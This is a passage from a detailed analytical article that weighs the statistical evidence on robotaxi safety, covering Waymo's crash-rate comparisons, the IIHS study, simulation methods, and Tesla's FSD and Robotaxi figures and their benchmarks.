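| Human injury crashes per million miles | Expected in 380,000 miles | Chance of none | Clean miles needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.77 (all Waymo's cities) | 1.43 | 24% | 0.79 million |
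| 3.25 (Austin) | 1.24 | 29% | 0.92 million |
| 2.78 (older benchmark) | 1.06 | 35% | 1.08 million |
| 1.63 (half the Austin rate) | 0.62 | 54% | 1.84 million |

The bottom row may be the fairest for some of the cities. Live in the Future cites a Reuters report that Tesla's service areas in Houston and Florida were limited to less busy neighbourhoods outside the city centres.

On any of these benchmarks, ordinary drivers could easily have had the same record. The record is still modest but useful evidence about such a new service, because it rules out some bad outcomes. If the cars had no injury crashes, their true rate was probably below 7.9 per million miles, which is about 2.4 times the human rate in Austin.

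Even this depends on what Tesla means by "notable", which it has not explained. Elluswamy added that any reports concerned other road users hitting stationary Tesla cars. Waymo's benchmark counts injury crashes regardless of fault, so it would include such a crash if anyone was hurt. A company can also choose to announce its record while it is still clean.

Miles driven before an injury crash would still count, although Live in the Future warns that a single such crash would restart the count. With one crash, Tesla would need about 1.7 million miles to beat the older benchmark, compared with 1.08 million with none. Its taxis had passed a million miles by early September, so the figures it published in October deserve more weight than the July claim.

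### Do minor crashes predict serious ones?

Comparing rates of common events takes fewer miles, because precision depends on the number of events rather than directly on the number of miles. But official records of common events are less complete. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes go unreported, which makes the benchmark for human drivers uncertain.

The number of serious crashes can be inferred from the number of minor ones only if the ratio between them is the same for software as for people, and Waymo's data suggest that it isn't. Human drivers in its areas have about 18 injury crashes for each one that causes a serious injury or death, while Waymo's cars have about 60. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's injury crashes would have predicted about ten serious crashes, but there were three. Waymo may report slight injuries more fully than human drivers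 do, which would explain part of the difference.

The rate of minor crashes could also make a system look safer than it is. A car might almost never scrape a bumper in slow traffic, yet fail to detect a white trailer across a highway, as Teslas on Autopilot did in 2016 and 2019. A low rate of minor crashes is good evidence that a system avoids the mistakes that cause them, but weaker evidence that it avoids others.

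### Software updates and new cities

The 3/*n* rule assumes a constant crash rate, but a software update can change that rate suddenly. Waymo combines the miles from all its releases because separating them by release would leave too few for firm conclusions about each.

Suppose a company releases new software every six weeks and its fleet drives 3.9 million miles a week. Each version then covers about 23 million miles. At Waymo's overall benchmark rate, human drivers would have around 88 injury crashes in that distance, so a large change in injury crashes would be obvious. But even if nobody died, the company could show only that the new version's death rate was below about 13 per 100 million miles, or 12 times the human rate.

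Miles driven before conditions changed are still useful evidence, but counting them in full would be overconfident. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) propose a way to give them partial credit. In their example, a car has driven in a city through autumn and winter, and an assessor is 90% confident that spring and summer will be no more dangerous. They calculate that 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure are worth about 120 summer ones.

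Suppose the car has also completed 200 summer scenarios without a failure. Adding the 1,000 winter scenarios raises the assessor's confidence that the car fails less than once per 1,000 scenarios from 84.4% to 89.9%. More winter driving would raise that confidence little further, because the assessor would still doubt that the seasons were comparable.

The example is favourable because the software stays the same and the driving probably gets easier. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues have not yet extended this method to software updates. Miles driven in Phoenix should count for even less when a company starts operating in a snowy city, where it has no good reason to expect easier driving.

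### Failures that happen together

The rule also assumes that crashes are independent. This is roughly true of human drivers, because one person falling asleep at the wheel doesn't make thousands of others do the same. But all the cars in a driverless fleet may run the same software, so one fault can affect them all at once.

Suppose a fleet averages ten crashes a year. If the crashes are independent, the chance of a year without any is about 1 in 22,000. If they come in batches of ten, each caused by a single shared fault, the chance is 37%. In that case, a year without crashes would be weak evidence of safety, however many miles the fleet had driven.

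Waymo's taxis have already had problems that affected many vehicles. Many stopped in the road during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025. Earlier that year, Waymo recalled about 1,200 vehicles after a series of minor collisions, according to a Reuters report cited in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025).

Even one car's decisions are not fully independent. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study software that decides whether a car should intervene to avoid danger, and call the assumption that its successive decisions are independent "only approximate, at best". They also warn about logs that record a failure but not its type. An analyst with such a log can't tell a car that braked for nothing from one that failed to brake for a pedestrian, and may reach dangerously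 optimistic conclusions even when trying to be cautious.

One response is to deploy in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe earlier work in which a company starts with limited driving and expands as it builds a safe record. A fault shared by all the cars then affects fewer of them if it appears early.

### Replayed crashes and near misses

Developers can learn something about fatal crashes without waiting for their own cars to have any. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver, who had to respond.

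These results suggest that the software would prevent many deaths that human errors now cause. They don't show what new crashes the software might cause, such as by stopping suddenly on a fast road for no good reason, because every case in the sample began with a human error.

Near misses are much more common than crashes. A standard measure of how close they come is time to collision, which is the time until two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. Two cars 20 metres apart and closing at 10 metres per second have two seconds. Counting close calls doesn't show how many would turn into crashes. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) explains how analysts use *extreme value theory* to estimate this. They fit a curve to the closest calls and extend it to a time to collision of zero, when the vehicles touch. This predicts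 a crash rate without any crash records.

*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes how Anis and colleagues used sensor data from self-driving cars to estimate crash risk on major roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

The method works best when crashes are near misses that went slightly worse. A car that tends to brake late for pedestrians will have many close calls before it hits one, but a car that occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian at all may have no warning signs in its data.

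### Simulated traffic

Simulation lets researchers create dangerous situations on demand, but researchers also need to know how often those situations happen on real roads. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that an outsider could run without access to a car's software.

The researchers first build simulated traffic from recordings of human driving. The simulated drivers sometimes fail to notice a nearby vehicle, and the researchers adjust how often this happens until the crashes resemble those in real records. The simulator then makes dangerous moves more frequent and gives each resulting crash less weight. For example, if drivers cut in dangerously once in 10,000 encounters and the simulator makes them do it once in ten, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. In theory,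 this gives the same crash rate as ordinary simulated driving but takes far fewer miles.

The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), reports that human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles in a simulated copy of the University of Michigan's test track, compared with 3.00 in five years of real Michigan data. The match is encouraging, but because the researchers had tuned the simulation to crash records, it is only limited evidence that the simulation can predict anything new.

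They then tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. It crashed 3.01 times per thousand simulated miles, about 1,000 times the human rate, and passed only six of 14 tests of basic skills. When a pedestrian crossed the road away from a crosswalk, it crashed in 79% of cases. They also found that the system stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a fault its developers then fixed.

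The estimates depend on the details of the simulation. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes an earlier run of the same simulator, reported 4.16 crashes per thousand miles for Autoware and 1.86 per million for human drivers. Autoware's crash rate was therefore more than 2,000 times the human rate. That run also gave Autoware perfect information about the objects around it, so it didn't test whether Autoware's sensors would have detected them.

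A simulation can also be far too safe. In a pilot run for *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026), a standard model of a following driver kept such large gaps that it never collided, no matter how the car ahead braked. The researchers had to add more aggressive drivers before they could study crashes.

The Michigan study hasn't yet shown that its method works where it is most needed, on a commercial taxi that crashes about once in a million miles. At Autoware's crash rate, 10,000 miles of ordinary driving would produce about 30 crashes, enough to show that it is unsafe without a special method. Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla with an older version of Full Self-Driving on the real track, where it passed both of the skills they tested, but they meant only to show that such tests were feasible. A much stronger validation would be to predict a commercial taxi's crash rate before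 the service opened in a new city, then compare the prediction with its record there.

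## What do comparisons with human drivers show for Waymo?

By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver aboard, enough to compare its injury crashes directly with those of human drivers. Waymo reports that its taxis had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. An independent study of an earlier period, using a different method, found 81% fewer.

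Simply dividing crashes by miles would be misleading, because Waymo has to report scrapes to the government that a private driver would never mention. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of the collisions Waymo reported changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

### How to build a fair comparison

Waymo publishes its comparison on its Safety Impact Data Hub website. It divides the number of crashes it has reported under the federal Standing General Order by its driverless miles. It leaves out cases in which its car was legally parked or made no contact with anything, because police records don't include such vehicles either.

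Waymo calculates a benchmark crash rate for human drivers from police crash records and state mileage estimates for the counties where its taxis run. It includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. Human crash rates vary within a county, so Waymo weights each small area by the share of its taxis' miles driven there. For example, if its taxis drive 60% of their miles downtown, where people have six injury crashes per million miles, and 40% in a suburb where people have two, the benchmark is 4.4 per million miles.

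Waymo then adjusts the human crash rate for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo divides the recorded human rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. The estimate is national and may not fit every city. Without the adjustment, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be 74% below the human rate. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

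A fair comparison must also count the same thing for Waymo and human drivers. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Waymo's rate counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so it should be compared with the human rate of 3.3. Using 1.9 would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

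### What the Standing General Order covers

NHTSA issued the order in 2021, mainly to find defects and enforce recalls. Companies must report certain crashes if their automation was in use within 30 seconds of impact. At first they had to report crashes that caused any property damage, however slight.

An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 raised the reporting threshold for crashes without injuries. Companies must now report these crashes if the damage exceeds $1,000. Below that, they must report only single-vehicle crashes and those in which their own vehicle struck something. For example, Waymo does not have to report a crash in which another driver scrapes one of its cars and does $500 of damage.

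Waymo (2025) responded by no longer comparing itself with human drivers on all crashes involving any damage, because no human data follow the same uneven rule. It had already considered that benchmark its least trustworthy. The change should not affect its figures for crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags, which companies still have to report.

The order doesn't require companies to report their mileage, so IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its driverless miles voluntarily. The data also include only the worst injury in each crash, not the number of people hurt, and don't distinguish remote driving from remote assistance. Companies can redact their crash descriptions, sometimes entirely.

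### Waymo's results to June 2026

The hub gives the percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided, which together imply the counts below. The intervals use the exact Poisson method that Waymo applies to its crash rates. They treat the human rate as known, so they allow for chance but not for errors in the benchmark.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
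|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Pedestrian crash with injury | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Cyclist crash with injury | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |

All of these include crashes that were entirely someone else's fault.

Waymo seems to have had no new serious crashes in the first half of 2026, since its figures to December 2025 also imply three, over 170.7 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 20 more serious crashes in the 100 million miles Waymo has driven since. A few cases may be missing, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" in this category until it obtains the police report.

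Waymo's advantage is greatest at junctions, where its cars had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had 404. It is much smaller in front-to-rear crashes, where Waymo's cars had 88 and human drivers would have had 169. These crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

Results by city are less straightforward than they look:

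| Area | Driverless miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human injury crashes per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's crash rate varies much less between cities than the human rate does. Its reduction relative to human drivers is larger in San Francisco than in Phoenix mainly because people crash more often in San Francisco, although Waymo's cars also crash slightly more often there. Waymo could therefore increase its overall percentage reduction by moving taxis from Phoenix to San Francisco, without improving its software. The benchmarks also change with the service area. San Francisco's benchmark was 7.47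 in the December edition.

Waymo has had no serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. Even at the human rate, Waymo would have had a 15% chance of having none.

In October 2026 Waymo called its data "unequivocal" and said at least 841 people had avoided injuries. The hub's figure of 841 is an estimate of crashes avoided, not a minimum, and it depends on the correction for unreported crashes. Without that correction the estimate would be about 513, which is still a large reduction.

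### Earlier studies by Waymo and Swiss Re

The hub's method comes from a series of papers by Waymo's researchers. The main one, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, appeared in the peer-reviewed journal Traffic Injury Prevention in 2025. It covered 56.7 million driverless miles and sorted crashes into 11 types. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, it found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer at junctions. The hub's later figures are similar and cover almost five times the mileage.

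Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, worked with Waymo on two studies of insurance claims. The first covered 3.8 million miles, in which Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no claims for bodily injury. The second covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims.

Insurance claims are a useful check because they don't depend on what people tell the police. They also give some indication of who was responsible, since a liability claim comes from someone who thinks the other side should pay. But Waymo staff co-wrote both studies, so neither is independent evidence.

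### How IIHS counted the crashes

The best independent evidence comes from the IIHS study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It started with every federal crash report on a Level 4 vehicle from July 2021 to December 2024, including those from Cruise, Zoox and smaller developers. Companies had filed 1,692 records, but many were duplicates or updates, leaving 977 incidents.

The researchers removed 239 incidents because they happened off public roads or while a person was driving, or because they weren't really crashes, such as when a parking barrier came down on a car. They dropped two more because the descriptions were missing, which left 736.

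Next, the three researchers read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. They tried to ignore the costly sensors and the company name on the car. If an airbag had deployed, they always answered yes. If someone had complained of pain but then left the scene, they usually answered no. At least two of the three had to agree.

They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and kept both groups. Waymo had 89 of these 159 crashes, and 64 of the 89 happened with no driver in the car. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in that period, so the rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 crashes per million miles, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

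| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 million | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 million | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 million | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 million | 4% higher |

The Austin result is inconclusive because it is based on only two crashes. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times it.

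The result depends heavily on the screening. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes before screening, and counting all of them would have put Waymo's rate 83% above the human rate, while counting only the 25 definite cases would have put it 88% below. Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if the researchers had wrongly rejected about 139 of the 308 crashes they screened out. That seems very unlikely, because the federal data mention police involvement in only 16% of the rejected crashes across all companies, compared with 68% of the definite ones.

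Teoh and colleagues also looked at which vehicle hit the other in two-vehicle crashes. Waymo's driverless cars rear-ended another vehicle twice, 91% less often per mile than human drivers did. Other drivers rear-ended a Waymo 13 times, 40% less often than human drivers were rear-ended, but that difference could be due to chance.

### Why the figures differ

Waymo's headline figures are better than the 68% that IIHS found, mainly because IIHS included crashes that only damaged property. Two-thirds of its 64 Waymo crashes injured nobody. On injury crashes alone, the two sources almost agree:

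| | Waymo's hub | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | 50 million, to December 2024 |
| Treatment of unreported crashes | Raises the human injury rate | Removes minor crashes from Waymo's count |
| Human drivers compared | Same counties, weighted towards Waymo's streets | Whole urban areas |
| Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo and human | 0.67 and 3.77 | 0.28 and 1.49 |
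| Reduction in injury crashes | 82% | 81% |

Both of IIHS's injury rates are less than half of Waymo's corresponding rates, because IIHS excluded the slightest injuries and did not add unreported human crashes. It is reassuring that the two methods produced similar reductions, since they could easily have gone wrong in different ways.

The results differ most for San Francisco. Waymo's taxis stayed mostly within the dense city during the IIHS study, but the human drivers came from an urban area that includes Oakland and other places round the bay. Waymo has also noted that police records in California miss many crashes without injuries, which makes human drivers there look safer than they are. For injury crashes alone, the IIHS data show a 76% reduction in San Francisco, much closer to Waymo's 90%.

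### Drunk drivers, old cars and slow streets

In January 2026, before the IIHS study, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) collected the doubts of several independent researchers. Some of those doubts have since weakened.

A common objection is that the human average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues accept that beating this average doesn't make a car "safe". Comparing Waymo with the average shows what happens when its taxis replace ordinary traffic, but judging how well it drives requires a comparison with sober, attentive drivers. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for those drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. They would need an injury crash rate 82% below the human average to match Waymo, though, and removing drunk drivers alone would probably not lower the average that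 much.

The age of the cars people drive makes less difference to the comparison. The second Swiss Re study also compared Waymo with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims.

Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's transport research centre Mcity, told Zipper that Waymo had driven mostly on streets with limits of 35 mph or less, so the comparison with human driving was "not apples to apples". Waymo's benchmark partly addresses this by excluding freeways and accounting for the areas where its taxis drive. But it appears to treat fast main roads and quiet side streets alike within each small area. Speed limits could matter, because 48% of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or below, compared with 8% of the human ones.

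Waymo also can't adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. This may bias the comparison against Waymo, since human crash rates are higher late at night and 41% of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also consider the data limited because they cover only mapped urban roads.

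### Who did the counting?

Liu also said he hadn't seen "any unbiased, transparent analysis" and that researchers lacked the raw data. Waymo replied that anyone could download its crash and location data. The IIHS study has since provided much of the outside analysis Liu wanted, though not the controlled experiments he also asked for.

IIHS has some ties to Waymo. Its chief research officer praises the company's openness on the hub, and two of the study's authors helped Waymo researchers write a checklist for such studies. Still, IIHS funded the study itself and made its own judgements about each crash. Waymo supplied the mileage, but it would have had to overstate it about threefold to produce the whole 68% reduction.

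Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher whom Waymo (2026) quotes in its June update, thinks the consistent results across cities strengthen the conclusions. Waymo chose to publish that comment, so it deserves less weight than the IIHS figures.

Missy Cummings, who runs a robotics centre at George Mason University, objects that remote staff may contribute to Waymo's safety record. Waymo cites the outside audit of its remote assistance, but the audit examined how the company runs the service, not how much help the cars need.

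### Empty cars

Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Zipper that he would expect robotaxis to cause a third as much harm to their occupants as ordinary taxis, because robotaxis spend about half their time empty.

The IIHS data support his point. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes, the car was empty. Nobody was injured in 81% of those crashes, compared with 55% of the crashes with someone aboard. But empty seats can't explain most of the reduction, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by 82% as well.

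Liu suspected that robotaxi passengers might not wear seat belts, which would make crashes deadlier. In the IIHS sample, at least one person was unbelted in five of the 33 occupied cars, but that is too few cars to confirm or rule out this suspicion.

### Two deaths

When Zipper wrote, Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles and been in two fatal crashes, though they were not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, divided the miles by the deaths and got a worse rate than the American average of one death per 80 million miles.

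This comparison is weak because Waymo's figure rests on two fatal crashes, which are compatible with a true rate anywhere from one per 18 million miles to one per 525 million. It also mixes units, since the national figure is for deaths, while Waymo's is for fatal crashes involving one of its cars. One of the two was a seven-car crash in San Francisco, which would have counted as seven involvements by the same method if people had been driving all seven cars.

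Raifman and Koopman both accept that Waymo has driven too few miles for a firm conclusion about deaths. Koopman estimates that this would take around 2 billion miles. Waymo would need more than eight years to reach that distance at its mid-2026 pace, or less than two years with a fleet five times as large.

Zipper concluded that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver. The answer is now known for injury crashes involving Waymo on city streets, but it is still unknown for deaths.

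### Harm without a crash

In early March 2026, a driverless Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, according to a Verge report reposted by thevergetoday.pages.dev. The car didn't hit anything, so the incident doesn't affect Waymo's crash rate. Zipper lists other incidents, including cars that drove into floodwater or through a police operation where officers had their guns drawn.

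Waymo replies that its comparison counts crashes in which another driver hits a taxi that has stopped in the road. But the comparison leaves out a crash if the driver swerves round the taxi and hits someone else, because nothing touched Waymo's car. It also leaves out delays to ambulances, for which there is no human benchmark. California's new reports on immobilised cars may eventually show how often Waymo's taxis block traffic.

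### More traffic

Zipper's last objection is that safer cars could still lead to more crashes if they increase the amount of driving. Waymo answers that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% to cancel out the benefit, which it thinks unrealistic.

That answer leaves out how Waymo's passengers would otherwise have travelled. Waymo's injury crash rate is about 18% of the human rate. If half its miles are empty, it drives two miles for every passenger mile, so each passenger mile has about 36% of the risk of a mile in a human-driven car. A ride that replaces a train trip still adds a little risk, so Waymo reduces injury crashes only if more than about 36% of its passenger miles replace human driving. The break-even point would be lower if they replaced human-driven taxis, which also travel empty between customers, and higher if they replaced private cars on quieter streets than Waymo's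 benchmark assumes.

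## What do the safety figures of Tesla and other developers show?

Tesla publishes separate safety figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and Robotaxi. The quarterly report on the supervised product covers billions of miles, all with an owner responsible for watching the road, so a good result there is little evidence of how safe Robotaxi is. The first Robotaxi report, from October 2026, covers about 3.1 million miles of taxi service.

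### What Tesla counts as a collision

In the supervised report, a *major* collision is one that sets off an airbag or a similar restraint. A *minor* collision is a lighter impact that the airbag computer still registers. The cars send this data automatically, so Tesla doesn't depend on owners to report crashes, but the data doesn't show who was hurt. *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* notes that Tesla gives no injury rates and uses airbag deployment as a proxy for severity. This proxy is reasonable for people inside the car but poor for pedestrians, because hitting a person rarely sets off an airbag.

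Tesla counts a collision against the software if the software was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. This includes crashes in which the driver grabbed the wheel at the last moment. However, if the driver takes over from the software in a dangerous situation and crashes ten seconds later, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving.

Early in 2026 Tesla reported 5.3 million miles per major collision in North America, which it said was seven times better than the US average, according to *Tesla’s FSD Logs 8.2B Miles with 7x Fewer Collisions*. In July, 凤凰网科技 reported that Tesla's annual impact report put its rate of major collisions at one-eighth of the average and its rate of minor ones at one-seventh. By November Tesla was claiming nine times fewer major collisions.

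Federal filings allow a rough check of Tesla's figure. Motorhead counts 950 crashes between January and September 2026 in which a Tesla was using driver assistance and an airbag deployed. Tesla's announced mileage totals suggest that owners drove between four and five billion supervised miles in those months. That is one airbag crash every 4.2 to 5.3 million miles, which is close to Tesla's figure. Tesla is the source of both sets of data, so the match only shows that they are consistent.

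Motorhead argues that the software is getting less safe, because these crashes rose faster than mileage. Crashes were up 160% from a year earlier on highways and 186% on other roads. Owners are also using the software more in cities, and the share of miles driven off the highway rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. Even if every crash happened off the highway, that shift would raise the overall crash rate by only 17%. If crashes outpaced mileage by much more than that, the shift can't fully explain the increase. New users or less attentive owners might also have contributed.

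### How Tesla estimates the average driver

Tesla estimates the US average for major collisions by dividing the total miles driven by all vehicles in the country by the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle was towed away. This was the closest match it could find in government data to its own measure, which counts only cars whose own restraints deployed. The match is loose because the US figure also includes cars towed for damage such as a bent wheel, even if their airbags never fired, and cars that were driven away from a crash in which another car was towed. Counting these vehicles probably makes human drivers look worse than they would under Tesla's definition.

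The national data also don't separate highways from other roads in the way Tesla does, so Tesla estimates the split using ratios from its own manually driven cars. It estimates the rate of minor collisions in the same way. If its manually driven cars had three minor collisions for every major one, for example, Tesla would multiply the national rate of major collisions by three. Its widely quoted US average of one minor collision every 229,000 miles is therefore an estimate, which assumes that people in older cars of other makes have the same ratio of minor to major collisions as Tesla owners.

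Tesla acknowledges that these assumptions could raise or lower the average. It says the more direct comparison is between Teslas with the software on and Teslas driven manually.

### Same cars, with and without the software

Tesla's *Article 39*, an online dashboard of evidence for European regulators, makes that comparison by type of road. The table shows how much lower the rate of major collisions was with the software on. "Active safety" means features, such as automatic emergency braking, that work while a person drives.

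| Type of road | Compared with manual driving with active safety | Compared with manual driving without it |
|---|---|---|
| Main roads (arterials) | 69% lower | 90% lower |
| Urban collector roads | 50% lower | 74% lower |
| Local streets | 40% lower | 71% lower |

Teslas using supervised Full Self-Driving had 1.7 to 3.2 times fewer major collisions than similar cars with the same safety features. That is a substantial advantage, but far smaller than the sevenfold to ninefold reductions Tesla advertises. The two columns also imply that manually driven Teslas with active safety crash half to two-thirds less often than those without it. Much of the gap between Teslas and the average American car may therefore come from Teslas being newer and having automatic braking, which owners get without paying for Full Self-Driving.

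Owners also choose when to use the software. According to the dashboard, its fleet studies don't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the driving. For example, cars might crash once per million miles on dry roads and four times per million on wet ones, whoever is driving. If owners did 5% of their supervised miles in the wet but 30% of their manual ones, the supervised rate would be 1.15 crashes per million miles and the manual rate 1.9. Although the software prevented no crashes, it would appear to prevent about 40% of them, as it does on local streets in Tesla's data.

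The 69% reduction on main roads is much harder to explain this way. Owners would have to do about three-quarters of their manual driving in the wet and never use the software in those conditions. The software and its supervisor together are probably safer on main roads than a person driving alone, although the margin is uncertain.

That result reflects the combined performance of the software and the supervising driver. If supervisors catch 95% of the failures that would otherwise cause a major collision, then software that has one such collision every 5.3 million miles under supervision would have one every 265,000 miles without it. If they catch 99%, it would have one every 53,000 miles. Tesla publishes nothing that would show which is closer. It tells the European regulators that judging the system only on how it performs manoeuvres would be a "fundamental mischaracterization", since driver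 monitoring and the driver's ability to take over are part of its safety design. That is a fair description of a Level 2 product, but it also means that Tesla can't use the same figures to show that the car is ready to drive alone.

### The rest of the European evidence

Tesla built the dashboard to support its request for exemptions from European rules on driver assistance. It wanted the car to start manoeuvres by itself without reminding the driver to hold the wheel, and sometimes to exceed the speed limit to match surrounding traffic. The dashboard contains eight studies:

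| Study | What Tesla measured | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mileage | Supervised miles in 2025 | Nearly 2 billion, including over 700 million off the highway in North America |
| 2. Warning signs | Emergency braking, harsh acceleration and hard cornering | 74–84%, 83–95% and 55–75% fewer events than in manual driving |
| 3. Lane changes | Collisions and driver attention around lane changes | 99% fewer minor collisions on highways and 95% fewer elsewhere |
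| 4. Fatigue | Signs of tiredness in highway drivers | 67% fewer |
| 5. Collisions | Major and minor collisions by type of road | Major collisions 40–69% lower; minor ones 48–59% lower |
| 6. Test fleet | Engineering cars in eight European countries | No collisions due to the software's performance in 793,000 miles |
| 7. Fixed routes | Over 230,000 encounters with traffic lights, roundabouts and the like in six European cities | Over 99% passed, with no safety-critical events |
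| 8. Speed | 708 samples in which the car exceeded the detected limit | At or below the median speed of traffic in 98% of high-speed cases |

The design of some of these measures favours the software. Automatic emergency braking activates when the human or software driving the car brakes too late, so it should activate less often if the software brakes early or an alert supervisor brakes first. In the lane-change study, the manual group presumably includes people who swerved to avoid something, and those lane changes are dangerous even when the person drives well.

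The test fleet's record is good but short. By Tesla's own estimate of the US average, ordinary drivers would have about one major collision over 793,000 miles, with roughly a one-in-three chance of having none. The record also excludes collisions that Tesla attributed to causes other than its software, and trained staff were supervising the cars.

The fixed routes covered far more events, but a pass rate of 98.9% in 6,974 roundabout tests means about 77 failures, none of which Tesla classed as safety-critical. With no safety-critical events in 230,000 encounters, the true rate is probably below one in 77,000. If a mile of city driving involves five such encounters, that limit is equivalent to about one safety-critical event every 15,000 miles. That rate may be acceptable for a supervised product, but a driverless taxi would need a far lower one.

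### Fourteen crashes with monitors aboard

Tesla reported 14 Robotaxi crashes in about the first eight months of its Austin service, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). The cars carried safety monitors. Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, used an estimate of 800,000 miles, which gives one crash every 57,000 miles. That rate looks four times as high as the rate for human drivers, which Tesla puts at one minor collision every 229,000 miles in the US.

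This compares two very different kinds of crash. The 14 crashes included two in which a car backed into an object, at 1 mph and 2 mph, and one in which the car was stationary when it and a bus collided. Such gentle contacts would hardly count as minor collisions in Tesla's supervised report. The most worrying of the five crashes that Gioino described was with a fixed object at 17 mph.

Other benchmarks give different results. EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) puts the taxis' crash rate at about nine times the human rate, assuming people have one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. When human crashes not reported to police are included, the multiple falls to 3.5. The 500,000-mile figure appears to count crashes rather than the vehicles involved. Counting vehicles would cut the multiple from nine to about five, but this would still compare all of the taxis'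 reportable crashes, however minor, with only the human crashes reported to police.

When IIHS screened Waymo's driverless crashes for the same reason, it kept 17% of them. If the same share of Tesla's crashes qualified, Tesla would have had two or three qualifying crashes, or about one every 330,000 miles, which is roughly the national rate for human drivers. More than 17% would probably qualify, though, because Tesla filed under a higher reporting threshold than Waymo did in those years. Nobody has shown that the early Robotaxis crashed four times as often as people, but they did no better than people on any of these benchmarks, even with an employee aboard to prevent crashes.

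### Tesla's first Robotaxi report

On 22 October 2026 Tesla published its first safety report on the taxis. DoNews (2026), in *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告*, a short machine-written news item, gives the main figures. By 18 October the taxis had driven 4.99 million km (3.1 million miles). Tesla reported no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. Tesla estimated from police data that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four airbag deployments over the same distance.

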